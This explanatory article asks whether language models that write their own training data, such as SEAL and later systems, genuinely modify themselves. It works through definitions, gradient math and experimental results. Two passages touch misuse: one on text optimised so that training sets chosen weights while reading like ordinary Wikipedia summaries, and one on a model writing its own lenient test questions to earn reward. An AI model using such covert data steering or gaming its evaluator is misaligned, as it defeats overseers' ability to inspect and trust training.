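# Whether generating one's own training data counts as genuine self-modification

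## What it can mean for a trained model to change itself

In computing, self-modification means that a program alters itself. Speculation about machines that improve themselves goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine able to design machines better than itself. Interest has grown with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because some of these models now take part in their own training. In a method named SEAL, for instance, a language model writes the text for its own next round of training and in some cases also picks the training settings. The training changes its behaviour lastingly. Researchers use the word "self-modification" in several senses, and whether such a model has modified itself depends on which one is meant. Much of the disagreement concerns machinery outside the model.

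### The parts of a training run

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of one). The numbers in the chain that determine its behaviour are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has billions of them. The architecture is how many layers the chain has, how wide they are and how they connect. Engineers normally fix the architecture before training, so training changes only the weights.

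Training needs data, which for a language model is mostly text, and a loss, the formula that scores how wrong the model is on a piece of that data. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

Gradient descent turns this score into a change of weights. For each weight, calculus supplies a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. The optimizer, the rule that makes the change, then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

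θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) for the list of slopes, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A single weight is enough to see it work. Suppose the weight w is 2 and the loss is (w − 5)², so the best value would be 5 and the loss is now 9. The slope at 2 is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. With a learning rate of 1 the weight jumps to 8, overshoots, and the loss is 9 again. Optimizers in common use also keep running averages of past slopes, but the principle is the same.

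A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. While it answers a question, only its activations change. These are the temporary values it computes from its input, and they disappear when the exchange ends.

Fine-tuning means taking a trained model and training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal contracts or examples of good customer service. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation and memory, so engineers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product the network adds to W, so the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. The 16 is called the rank, and a low rank limits the changes that BA can express. Gradient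 descent trains A and B as it would have trained W, and engineers can later remove BA to recover the original model.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. The model makes several attempts at a task, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and the update makes the attempts with high rewards more probable. The scorer may be a person, a test that runs the model's code, or another model. The text that drives the update therefore comes from the model being trained. This has been ordinary practice for years, so if training on one's own output were enough for self-modification, self-modification would already be common. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 recent papers on self-improvement and puts 340 of them in a category where models generate the data, rewards or teaching signals that update their own weights.

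### Three standards for self-modification

The least demanding standard, called the any-change standard here, requires only that a system alter its own code or weights. Its closest counterpart in the older literature is the lowest of the three levels into which Yampolskiy (2015) sorts software by degree of self-modification in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. At this level, which he calls simply self-modification, a program rewrites its own code without changing the underlying algorithm or getting better at anything. His examples are viruses that disguise themselves from detection software and programs that scramble their code to hinder reverse engineering.

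Yampolskiy's middle level is self-improvement in a weak sense. A genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate solutions, may tune a program's settings against a fixed measure of success, but it is unlikely to make the program fundamentally more capable, and the gains soon shrink. He illustrates this with a compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 percent, the second by 3, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The top level is recursive self-improvement, in which each new version is better than the last at producing the version after it. Engineering a faster kind of memory would qualify a system for this level, but buying more memory would not. *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), the conference version of the work, adds that recursive improvement is a kind of improvement,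 which is itself a kind of modification.

Yampolskiy's lowest level concerns source code, and he does not mention network weights there. The idea extends easily to weights, which do for a network much of what code does for an ordinary program, but then any program that ships with its own retraining routine qualifies. Two recent surveys use definitions that are only slightly stricter. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe self-improvement as a self-induced update that a system obtains and commits to its own weights or to its scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory and tools around the model. They do expect such updates to add up to gains in capability. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, apply the stronger term, recursive self-improvement, to any process in which a system takes part in modifying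 itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised system from then on. Because the system only has to take part, this definition allows a lot of human help.

A much stricter standard, which we can call full control, requires that a system be able to alter every variable that governs its behaviour and its learning. The idea goes back to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1993, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) express it compactly in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*. A conventional network controls its own activations, but only a fixed outside algorithm changes its weights, so a researcher has to decide part of how the system learns in advance. In what they call a self-referential architecture, the network controls all its variables. They write this as φ ← g_φ(x), where φ stands for weights, activations and outputs together. The network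 g, running on φ, takes an input x and produces new values for φ itself. Schmidhuber had the same aim for his Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile.

Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, also switch to something like this stricter standard when they discuss history. They write that true self-improvement requires a system to inspect and rewrite its own operating logic, heuristics or learning algorithms, whereas standard machine learning adjusts parameters inside a fixed architecture. Two early learning programs, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 and Arthur Samuel's checkers player of 1959, do not meet this standard because their learning rules never changed. A modern network that updates its weights by a fixed rule seems to fail it too, yet it can satisfy the definition the same survey gives for modern agents.

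The argument for full control is that any part a system cannot change remains the designer's work, but there is also an argument against treating full control as an ideal. Yampolskiy left open whether a self-improving system should be able to modify all of itself, or whether some parts, such as its encoded goals and the module that verifies changes, must stay unchanged from one generation to the next. If nothing stays constant, it is hard to be sure that later versions are still working on the original problem, so careful designers might build a system that lacks full control.

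Several surveys from 2026 draw the line elsewhere, at whether a change that the system keeps also alters how the next improvement is made. This is the improver standard, where the improver is the part of a system that proposes or produces improvements. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make it the defining question for recursive self-improvement in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. For them, a system that repeatedly updates its memory, skills or weights under a fixed rule is doing ordinary learning during use. They count programs that search for better algorithms by generating candidates, testing them and keeping the best only as forerunners, since the rules for proposing and testing stay largely fixed.

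*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. A robot that improves with practice has gained a capability. If it also works out that it lacks experience of objects slipping, revises how it gathers practice or feedback, and reuses that revision in later training, it has changed the process that produces capability. An optimizer that only accumulates running averages does not count as changing that process, because the procedure it follows stays the same.

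Changing an improver may make it worse. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish corrections to a single answer, lasting changes to things like weights or memory, changes to the improver, and changes to the evaluator that defines success. They warn that an improver is not more effective just because it can be edited. Yampolskiy's top level requires the improver to get better as well as change. Using his levels, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, placed virtually all current language models and agents in the middle and found no deployed system that had convincingly reached the top. They also called the middle level "weak RSI" (recursive self-improvement), where Yampolskiy had written only "weak self-improvement".

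A spam filter can meet one standard for self-modification and fail others. Suppose a mail program contains a small neural network and runs a script every night that fine-tunes the network on the messages users flagged that day. The program has altered its own weights, so it passes the any-change standard. It does not have full control, because no part of it can change the script, the loss or the architecture. It also fails the improver standard, because the same script will run in the same way the next night on whatever users flag.

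The engineers could add a routine that tries changes to the script, such as a different learning rate or way of picking messages, and keeps whichever version filters best on a test they wrote. The program would then meet the improver standard, because each change it kept would alter how it improves the next night. It would still lack full control, because it could not change its architecture or the engineers' test. Conversely, a network might have full control, with write access to all its variables, but never change anything that affects how it learns. The standards can disagree in this way because full control concerns what a system could do, while the other two concern what it has done.

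The improver standard is especially hard to apply to models that write their own training data. If the network in the plain nightly script labels the day's mail itself and trains on those labels, the weights that change tonight will produce tomorrow's labels. One can say that the next improvement now has a changed source, or that the procedure has not changed. Niu and colleagues give some support to both readings. They class repeated weight updates under a fixed rule as ordinary learning, but they also describe the recursive loop as one in which the modified system takes part in the next cycle.

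### Five questions to ask of any such system

One problem is that each standard reduces several matters to a single yes or no. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) separates some of them: how long a change persists, how much of the system can change, and how far the system runs the loop without outside intervention. It also divides a round of improvement into separate operations, in which an updater generates candidate changes, an evaluator guides the selection among them, and a last step commits the chosen one. Five questions cover these distinctions and apply to a spam filter that updates nightly as well as to a language model. For each question, the table compares ordinary fine-tuning with a case in which the model takes over that part.

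| Question | Ordinary fine-tuning | If the model took this part over |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the change? | Engineers pick the data and the settings | The model writes the data or picks the settings |
| What computes it? | Gradient descent | The model puts out new values for its own weights |
| Which parts may change? | The weights, or only a LoRA add-on | The loss, the optimizer and the architecture are open to change as well |
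| Who accepts it? | Engineers compare the old and new model on a test | The model's own test or judgement settles what stays |
| Who makes the next one? | The same engineers, by the same procedure | The changed model, perhaps by a changed procedure |

The answers can vary independently. A model might write all its own training data but have no say in whether the result is kept. Another might compute its own weight changes at the request of an engineer who chose the task and will check the outcome. Gong and colleagues make the same point about their three dimensions, which they do not treat as ascending levels of intelligence.

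Deciding whether to accept a change is the step people have been slowest to hand over, at least in published research. Chen, Wang and Qu sort systems by how improvements are validated: by a person who reviews each change, by an automatic signal with people auditing the results, or without any outside check. Nearly all the papers they surveyed belong to the second group, where a test suite, a proof checker or a trained scoring model evaluates each change and people decide what to deploy.

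## Choosing the data: how SEAL retrains a model on its own text

Researchers were training language models on the models' own text well before SEAL. In STaR, a method from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, and a script keeps the attempts that end in the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them. Later methods let the model grade its own attempts, which removed the need for an answer key. All of these methods choose training data by scoring the text itself, either by checking its answer or by having a model rate it.

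Other researchers rewrite documents so that a model can learn facts from them. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) report in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that fine-tuning on a document as it stands works poorly, because a model needs to see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different phrasings. They have a model expand a small collection of documents into much more text, using a recipe that people designed.

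Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *Self-Adapting Language Models* and changed what the score measures. Their method, SEAL, fine-tunes a copy of the model on text the model wrote, tests the copy, and scores the text by the result. The text, which they call a self-edit, contains training data or a choice of training settings, depending on the task.

### One passage through the loop

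The main experiment uses SQuAD, a collection of passages with reading-comprehension questions. The prompt usually includes the passage along with the question, but SEAL leaves it out, so the model can answer only from what its weights contain.

An invented passage might describe a bridge that opened in 1911, replaced a ferry dating from 1780, and was built of steel because the local stone was too soft. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, receives the passage and a prompt asking for a list of its implications. In this list, called the self-edit, the model might write that people crossed by boat before 1911, that the ferry ran for 131 years, and that soft stone ruled out a masonry bridge.

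A script splits the list into short training documents, one per line, and adds the original passage. The inner loop then runs LoRA fine-tuning over these documents ten times and produces adapted weights. The adapted model is tested without the passage, typically on about five questions such as "What did the bridge replace?" GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, compares each answer with SQuAD's reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

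The model writes five self-edits for the passage. For each one, the script trains and tests three copies of the model, each with a different random seed. Suppose that copies trained on the first self-edit answer 60 percent of the questions correctly on average, and that the others lead to 20 or 40 percent. The script keeps the first self-edit and discards the other four, along with every adapted copy. Doing the same for 49 more passages brings the total to 750 small training runs, which take about six hours on two high-end graphics processors.

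Fifty pairs remain, each matching a prompt and its passage with the best self-edit for that passage. The outer loop fine-tunes the original model on these pairs, which makes it more likely to write similar lists for later passages. The main experiment ran two rounds of this process.

SEAL therefore trains on the same list twice. The inner loop trains a copy of the model to produce the list with no passage before it, which puts the facts about the bridge into the copy's weights. The outer loop trains the model to produce the list in response to the passage, which teaches it a way of taking notes. The test passages do not overlap with the training passages, so a higher score after the outer loop must come from better notes.

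### The objective and the update rule

Write C for the passage, τ for its questions and answers, SE for a self-edit and θ for the weights. The inner loop is θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. The outer loop tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E_(C,τ) E_(SE ~ p_θ(·|C)) [ r(SE, τ, θ) ]

This is the average reward r over all passages and all the self-edits the model might write for them. The reward is 1 if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's score on τ, and 0 otherwise. The passage experiment uses a stricter rule, in which only the best of the five self-edits earns a 1.

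The weights θ enter this formula in two places. They determine which self-edits the model is likely to write, and they are also the starting point for the copy that the self-edit retrains. Calculus can handle the first dependence, but the second runs through an entire training run and ends in a yes-or-no result, which has no useful slope. Zweiger and colleagues therefore treat each reward as a fixed number. With N passages and M self-edits for each, the slope becomes approximately

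∇J(θ) ≈ (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇ log p_θ(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

Self-edits with reward 0 drop out of the sum, and those with reward 1 contribute exactly what they would in ordinary fine-tuning, so the reinforcement learning amounts to fine-tuning on the self-edits that helped. This method, called ReST-EM, is close to what STaR does with correct reasoning. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, but found the training unstable.

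The value of a self-edit depends on the weights it is applied to, so notes that help the model in round one may add little in round two. The model therefore writes new self-edits every round, and the script tests them on the current weights.

### How much the self-written text helps

Zweiger and colleagues tested the results on 200 new passages with 974 questions in all, both by retraining the model separately for each passage and by retraining it once on text from all 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers reported in the June 2025 version of their paper.

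| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's self-edits, before reinforcement | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and text from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's self-edits, after reinforcement (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In the first column, fine-tuning on the passage alone adds less than a point. Adding implications the model wrote itself, before any reinforcement learning, raises the score another 6.2 points. That gain requires only prompting a model for implications and fine-tuning on them. The outer loop adds the remaining 7.3 points, and only this gain shows that the model became better at writing its own training data.

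The text does not have to be the model's own, either. Implications from GPT-4.1 did almost as well as SEAL's, trailing by 0.7 points, or about seven questions in 974. Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, later ran a variant of this test on the same number of passages and found 95 percent confidence intervals of about three points either way, so the result is best read as a tie. Even so, two rounds of practice brought a seven-billion-weight model level with a much larger one at this job.

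Better prompts alone produced some of the improvement that the outer loop did. Zweiger and colleagues noticed that self-edits could grow longer during training, so they tried asking for length directly. When the prompt requested "a long list of implications" instead of "a list", accuracy without any reinforcement rose from 39.7 to 49.3 percent. A prompt to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4 percent. Both beat the 47.0 percent that the default prompt reached after two rounds of reinforcement. Reinforcement still helped with the better prompts, and the rewriting prompt reached 55.6 percent. Zweiger and colleagues put the gain from reinforcement at roughly 6 to 11 points for every prompt, but their figures show a gain of only 2.5 points for the long-list prompt over the two rounds.

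The results of the 200-passage run call for more caution. The model wrote five self-edits per passage and was trained on all of them in a single run. In the June figures, SEAL comes first and GPT-4.1's text falls behind even the untrained model's. But according to the technology news site VentureBeat, the researchers later released a significantly expanded version of the paper. The web summary SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025) gives 58.2 percent for SEAL in this run and 59.4 for GPT-4.1's text, which would put SEAL behind if those are the revised results.

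### Choosing settings for grid puzzles

The second experiment gave the model control over training settings. It used ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model with no special preparation for ARC.

Earlier work had shown that briefly fine-tuning a model on a puzzle's own examples helps it solve the puzzle, especially with extra examples made by rotating, reflecting or resizing the grids. A person normally picks the transformations and training settings, but in SEAL the model picks them by filling in a short form. It switches four groups of transformations on or off, sets the learning rate and the number of passes over the data (epochs), and chooses whether the loss covers all tokens or only those of the output grid. The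 self-edit in this experiment therefore contains no training examples, which existing functions generate according to the form.

Training used 11 puzzles. The model wrote 15 forms for each, and the outer loop reinforced those that led a copy to the correct grid within 375 training steps. The test used eight other puzzles with five forms each, 40 attempts in all.

| Method | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
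| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 0 |
| Model's own settings, before reinforcement | 20 |
| Model's own settings, after reinforcement (SEAL) | 72.5 |
| Settings chosen by people | 100 |

The rise from 8 successes in 40 to 29 in 40 is large, but the test was narrow. Zweiger and colleagues chose puzzles that this small model could solve under the best human settings, so those settings were certain to score 100 percent. Because the human settings were the same for every puzzle, the model could also have scored perfectly by using one good set of settings throughout. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the model learned to fit the settings to the puzzle.

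### What stays changed

SEAL changes weights in two places and normally keeps only one of the changes. After each test, the script discards the adapted weights θ′, along with anything the copy learned about the bridge, and starts the next self-edit from θ again. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, describe SEAL in the same way, as do Cheong and colleagues, who built on SEAL's code. The outer update persists because it changes θ itself, and the changed model writes the next round's self-edits.

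The writer changes between rounds, and its test scores improve. Its inner-loop edits serve as trials and do not change it directly. The developers' fixed rule uses the trial results to select which of the model's own text to use for fine-tuning. Self-written data therefore does change the writer, but only the data that this rule selects.

The SEAL paper's abstract describes "persistent weight updates", and MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes a model that permanently takes in new information. These descriptions are accurate only if somebody decides to keep the adapted copy. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model one passage after another and kept every update, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The reward doesn't discourage this, since each self-edit is scored only on questions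 about its own passage.

Control over the loop divides as follows.

| Part of the loop | Passage experiment | ARC experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Model writes them, developers add the passage | Fixed functions make them, model switches functions on or off |
| Learning rate and number of epochs | Developers | Model |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | Developers | Model, from two options |
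| Form of the self-edit | Developers, through the prompt | Developers, through the prompt |
| Optimizer, LoRA rank, architecture | Developers | Developers |
| Test | SQuAD's questions, with GPT-4.1 as grader | The puzzle's known solution |
| Rule for keeping a self-edit | Best of five | Correct grid within 375 steps |

People wrote the questions that test each self-edit and another model marks the answers, although MIT News writes that the model "quizzes itself". Zweiger and colleagues count the dependence on ready-made questions among SEAL's limits, because most text comes without any. They suggest letting the model write its own questions while it still has the passage. The model would then be writing part of its own test, and weak or lenient questions would let weak notes earn rewards. SEAL is also slow, because testing a single self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas many other kinds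 of reinforcement learning need only a quick check of an answer. Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

The paper's language about self-modification is fairly careful. Zweiger and colleagues use the phrase "structured self-modification" when discussing future software agents that would write a self-edit after an interaction and so trigger an update of their own weights. They class SEAL as meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and call self-referential networks, which modify their own parameters, a natural extension of that work, which puts SEAL some way short of such networks. They also note that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits and earn rewards when its student improved. The training procedure would hardly change, but few people would call it self-modification, so the "self" in SEAL depends on the same set of weights both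 writing the edits and learning from them.

### Later systems that write their own data

SEAL's developers wrote the prompts that determine what kind of text the model produces, and the choice of prompt greatly affected the results. An obvious next step is to let the model write the prompt too, but there is an early hint in SEAL's published results that this is hard. Cheong and colleagues report from those results that when the model received a passage with no instruction, accuracy after training on its output was 13.8 percent, far worse than after training on the passage alone.

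Cheong and colleagues gave the model more guidance. In each round, Qwen3-8B proposed five templates, each combining an instruction for turning any passage into training text with LoRA settings such as rank, learning rate and number of epochs. The model applied each template to 50 passages, and the outer loop reinforced both the templates and the texts that worked best. In one version the model had no record of earlier attempts, while in the other its prompt included the two best and two worst templates so far, starting with four based on SEAL's own experiments. Cheong and colleagues left the original passage out of the training data so that any gain would come from the model's own text.

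The best human-written prompt, SEAL's request for rewrites, scored 50.3 percent before any reinforcement. The best model-written template scored 45.1 percent, in the version with the record. Without the record, accuracy stayed between 26 and 29 percent, as the model settled on metaphors, conditional statements and paradoxes. The extra freedom also created new ways to fail. With the first template tested in the version with the record, the adapted copies scored only 4.4 percent. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to too high a learning rate.

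The model's search for templates also narrowed quickly. When the model had the record, the similarity score for the five templates in each round rose from 0.81 to 0.98, and their training settings became identical. The templates converged on paraphrases followed by implications, a mixture of the two best human prompts in the record, and no template from the model ever displaced those two. Human prompts therefore contributed even to the 45.1 percent.

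Repeating the process also lowered accuracy, which fell from 50.3 to 40.7 percent over four rounds with the human rewriting prompt, while the rewrites became shorter. This resembles model collapse, the decline that can follow when models train repeatedly on their own output. Cheong and colleagues suspect that SEAL's practice of including the original passage helps to keep training stable. If they are right, part of SEAL's success came from human text that the model did not control. The comparison with SEAL is not exact, because they used a different model and grader and kept two winning texts per passage instead of one.

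Other follow-ups give more precise feedback on the generated text. SEAL rewards a self-edit as a whole, so a list of ten implications can earn a reward of 1 even if three of them were useless. In *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026), the model writes practice examples for the problem at hand, a scoring component gives each example a weight, and the model trains on the weighted set. The method then differentiates through that training step, which SEAL does not do, to estimate how much each example helped or hurt, and uses the estimates as rewards for writing the examples. *INFUSER* (2026) rewards a data generator in a similar way, using an influence score that approximates the same calculation.

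*Autodata* (2026) gives the whole job of creating data to an agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools. The agent writes a dataset, analyses it, and rewrites it until it judges the quality good enough. In one setup, the agent looks for examples that a strong model solves and a weak one does not, and the weak model is then trained on them. Developers can also search over changes to the agent's prompts and tools, and keep those that lead to better data.

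MASS, described in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct successor in one respect, because it has no throwaway copy. A 27-billion-weight Qwen model writes a plan for dividing a research task among several copies of itself, carries it out, compares the result with the best so far, and revises the plan. It then repeats the best plan several times, ranks the outcomes itself, and trains on the transcripts of the highest-ranked runs. The updated model does the planning, work and judging in the next cycle.

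After two cycles, the model's score per output token on four research benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the original model. This ratio can also rise because a model writes less, so a higher ratio does not necessarily mean better work. On three new research tasks, a stronger outside model preferred the trained model's work to the original's in 69.9 percent of comparisons. Lee and colleagues did not use this outside judge in training. The model's own judgements determined which transcripts became training data, a role that SEAL's model never had. The developers still wrote the ranking procedure and the loss formula.

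Zhang and Li survey more systems of this kind. R-Zero and Absolute Zero have a model propose its own tasks and learn from solving them, TT-SI trains temporary add-on weights while the model is in use, and SOLAR trains a model to propose strategies for adapting weights. MetaRSI goes beyond data and searches over training recipes. They observe that in all of these systems the model supplies the input to an optimizer, and gradient descent computes the new weights.

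## From data to weights: what the model controls and what gradient descent decides

A model that supplies only its own training data controls only part of the resulting change in its weights. The size of that part depends mostly on what the model knows about the rest of the training calculation.

### The update as a sum of steps

Fine-tuning repeats the gradient rule many times. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and the optimizer takes T steps, the final weights are

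θ_T = θ₀ − Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(xₜ; θₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1

Here xₜ is the training text at step t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and θₜ is the weights after the earlier steps. Whoever writes the data chooses the x's. Someone else usually sets the starting weights, the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps. In SEAL's puzzle experiment, however, the model chose some of these settings.

Each slope depends on both the text and the current weights, so a text has no fixed effect. The same sentence moves the weights differently as the first example than as the hundredth, and it hardly moves them if the model already predicts it with near certainty.

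### Writing a chosen value with one example

A model with two weights shows how much an author can do with full information. It takes two inputs and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The loss is half the squared error, ½(prediction − y)², where y is the answer given in the training data. Gradient descent then changes the weights by this rule:

w_new = w + η (y − prediction) x

Suppose the weights are (1, 0), the learning rate is 0.1, and an author wants to change the second weight to 0.5 without changing the first. The author picks x = (0, 1), because a weight does not change when its input is zero. The model predicts 0, so with y = 5 the error is 5. One step adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the second weight, and the weights become (1, 0.5). To make the second weight 3 instead, the author would use y = 30.

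A single training example could overwrite a linear model of any size. If d is the list of changes the author wants to make to the weights, the example x = d with y = prediction + 1/η adds exactly d.

However, the author has to know the current weights and the rule. If the learning rate is really 0.01, the pair x = (0, 1), y = 5 moves the weights only to (1, 0.05). If the second weight really started at 2, the model predicts 2, the step is 0.3, and the weight ends at 2.3.

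Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, worked out the theory of such authors, which they call teachers. Write w* for the weights the teacher wants and g for the slopes that an example produces. After one step, the squared distance to the target is

‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. In the example above, the three terms are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5, which sum to zero. A teacher that knows the weights, the loss and the learning rate can choose the example that makes the total smallest. Sometimes one example is enough. If there is a limit on how large an example can be, the teacher needs more of them, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

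Liu and colleagues also built teachers with less information. One could see only the student model's outputs, and another queried the student to train an imitation of it. Both usually got the student to the target faster than ordinary training did, though the teacher that could see the weights was consistently faster than the one that saw only outputs.

Repetition can also make up for some missing knowledge. Training on the pair x = (0, 1), y = 5 fifty times at a learning rate of 0.1 moves the second weight from 0 to 4.97, and training on it five hundred times at 0.01 does the same. The starting value matters less with every pass, because only one value of that weight gives the answer 5. Whoever wrote this pair has specified an answer and left gradient descent to find the weight. In a large neural network, a vast number of weight settings give the same answer, so specifying the answer leaves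 the weights largely undetermined.

SEAL's model is in roughly this position. It sees the passage and an instruction to list implications, but not its weights, which Zweiger and colleagues say are infeasible to put in the prompt. At one token per weight, a seven-billion-weight model would need a prompt of seven billion tokens. The model also has less influence over its weights than the person writing data for the linear model had. That person could set a target of y = 30, but a language model's training text can only set tokens as targets, and the error signal for each token never exceeds 1 in size.

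SEAL's model gets information about its weights indirectly, through the outer loop's trials, much as a teacher without access to a student's weights learns by querying the student. But GPT-4.1 had no access to the weights and no practice in those trials, and its text for single passages worked about as well. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from text that would help many models, rather than from fitting the text to one set of weights.

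### Text optimised to change particular weights

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how precisely training text can control a real network's weights. The goal was to draw a QR code in the weights of GPT-2, an older language model, by ordinary training on text. The code would occupy a square of 21 by 21 weights in the output layer. Each weight's colour depended on whether it rose or fell during training, so the code required 441 weights to move in chosen directions.

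A second model, from the Llama 3.2 family, wrote the text by paraphrasing Wikipedia articles. In each round it produced 98,304 paraphrases, and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. For each of the 441 weights, a formula then measured how well the change Δ matched the wanted direction Y, which is 1 for up and −1 for down:

ln(1 + e^(−20·Y·Δ))

This number is close to zero when the weight has moved far enough in the right direction, and it grows when the weight moves in the wrong direction. Thrush and colleagues differentiated the average back through all 96 training steps and rewarded the writing model for each paraphrase by how much it had helped. One follow-up to SEAL does the same for a single step. They reset GPT-2 to its original weights before each new round. After 200 rounds and nearly 20 million paraphrases, training GPT-2 on the new text produced a code that a phone could scan.

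Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it took so much computation. To find out what the method needed, they repeated it with a smaller picture, the number 67 drawn in 42 weights. The picture came out perfectly only when they differentiated through all 96 steps, and even that took a second attempt with a different sample of articles. Differentiating through only eight steps or one gave worse pictures. The method worked with Adam, a common optimizer that scales each weight's step using running averages of past slopes, but not with plain gradient descent.

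Data can therefore set chosen properties of the weights, at least in a small model. The experiment controlled only the direction of 441 changes, not their size, in a model with more than 100 million weights. It also required the starting weights, the optimizer and the full course of training, none of which SEAL's model has access to. The writing model in this experiment didn't see them either. It was given an article to paraphrase, and a separate calculation used that information to set its rewards. No model changed itself here, since Llama wrote the text and GPT-2 was trained on it.

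Judging by the samples, a reader would have trouble guessing what the text was for. The paraphrases behind the 67 still looked like ordinary, somewhat clumsy Wikipedia summaries. When the goal was to shrink the output layer's weights overall, the text became strings of unrelated words. The link between text and goal was easier to see when the goal concerned the trained model's output. The model generating the text began to write Spanish stories when it was rewarded for lowering the loss on Spanish stories of a Llama model, which had replaced GPT-2 in the experiment, although its prompt never mentioned Spanish.

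### Does a fixed rule in between disqualify the author?

The case against calling any of this self-modification is that the model only supplies inputs to a training process, which then changes the weights. Zhang and Li, whose own system SELFWRITE has a model write weight changes without gradient descent, make this argument about SEAL. They say the model decides what to train on, while "SGD decides how every parameter moves", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training rule.

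This argument would also rule out ordinary self-modifying programs. Suppose a Python script contains the line "limit = 20". The script opens its own source file, replaces 20 with 30 and saves it, so the limit is 30 the next time it runs. Programmers would call this self-modifying code, yet a separate program, the interpreter, carries out the script's instructions. Other people wrote the interpreter, the script cannot alter it, and it determines where in memory the 30 goes. SELFWRITE also relies on fixed code to check a model's edit and add it to the weights. A fixed rule between the author and the change therefore cannot by itself settle whether the change counts as self-modification.

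In his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a neural network's training data and architecture as its source code. In his account, training "compiles the dataset into the binary", meaning the finished network, and programmers fix a failure by adding examples of the failing case. By that standard, a model that writes its own training data is editing its own source code.

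Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026), in *Compile by Training*, turned the analogy between training data and source code into a working tool. A user describes a function in plain language, such as sorting urgent emails from newsletters. Large models write examples of the function, and about a minute of fine-tuning turns them into a LoRA add-on for a small model that otherwise stays fixed. The quality of the examples matters a good deal. When a stronger model wrote a third of them, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 85.1 percent.

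But the tool is not exact. It scored 83.6 percent on a benchmark of functions that were hard for an earlier, faster method. A conventional compiler would be useless if its programs gave a wrong answer one time in six. Deng and colleagues advise people who need guaranteed correctness to check the outputs or keep ordinary code in control.

The analogy also fits the fine-tuning of a large model less well than it fits Karpathy's examples. He had in mind networks trained from scratch, where the dataset and the architecture account for nearly everything. When a model writes a few pages of data to retrain itself, its existing weights already determine most of how it will turn out, so the data resemble a small patch to an enormous program that the patch's author has never read.

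### Effects that the author did not write

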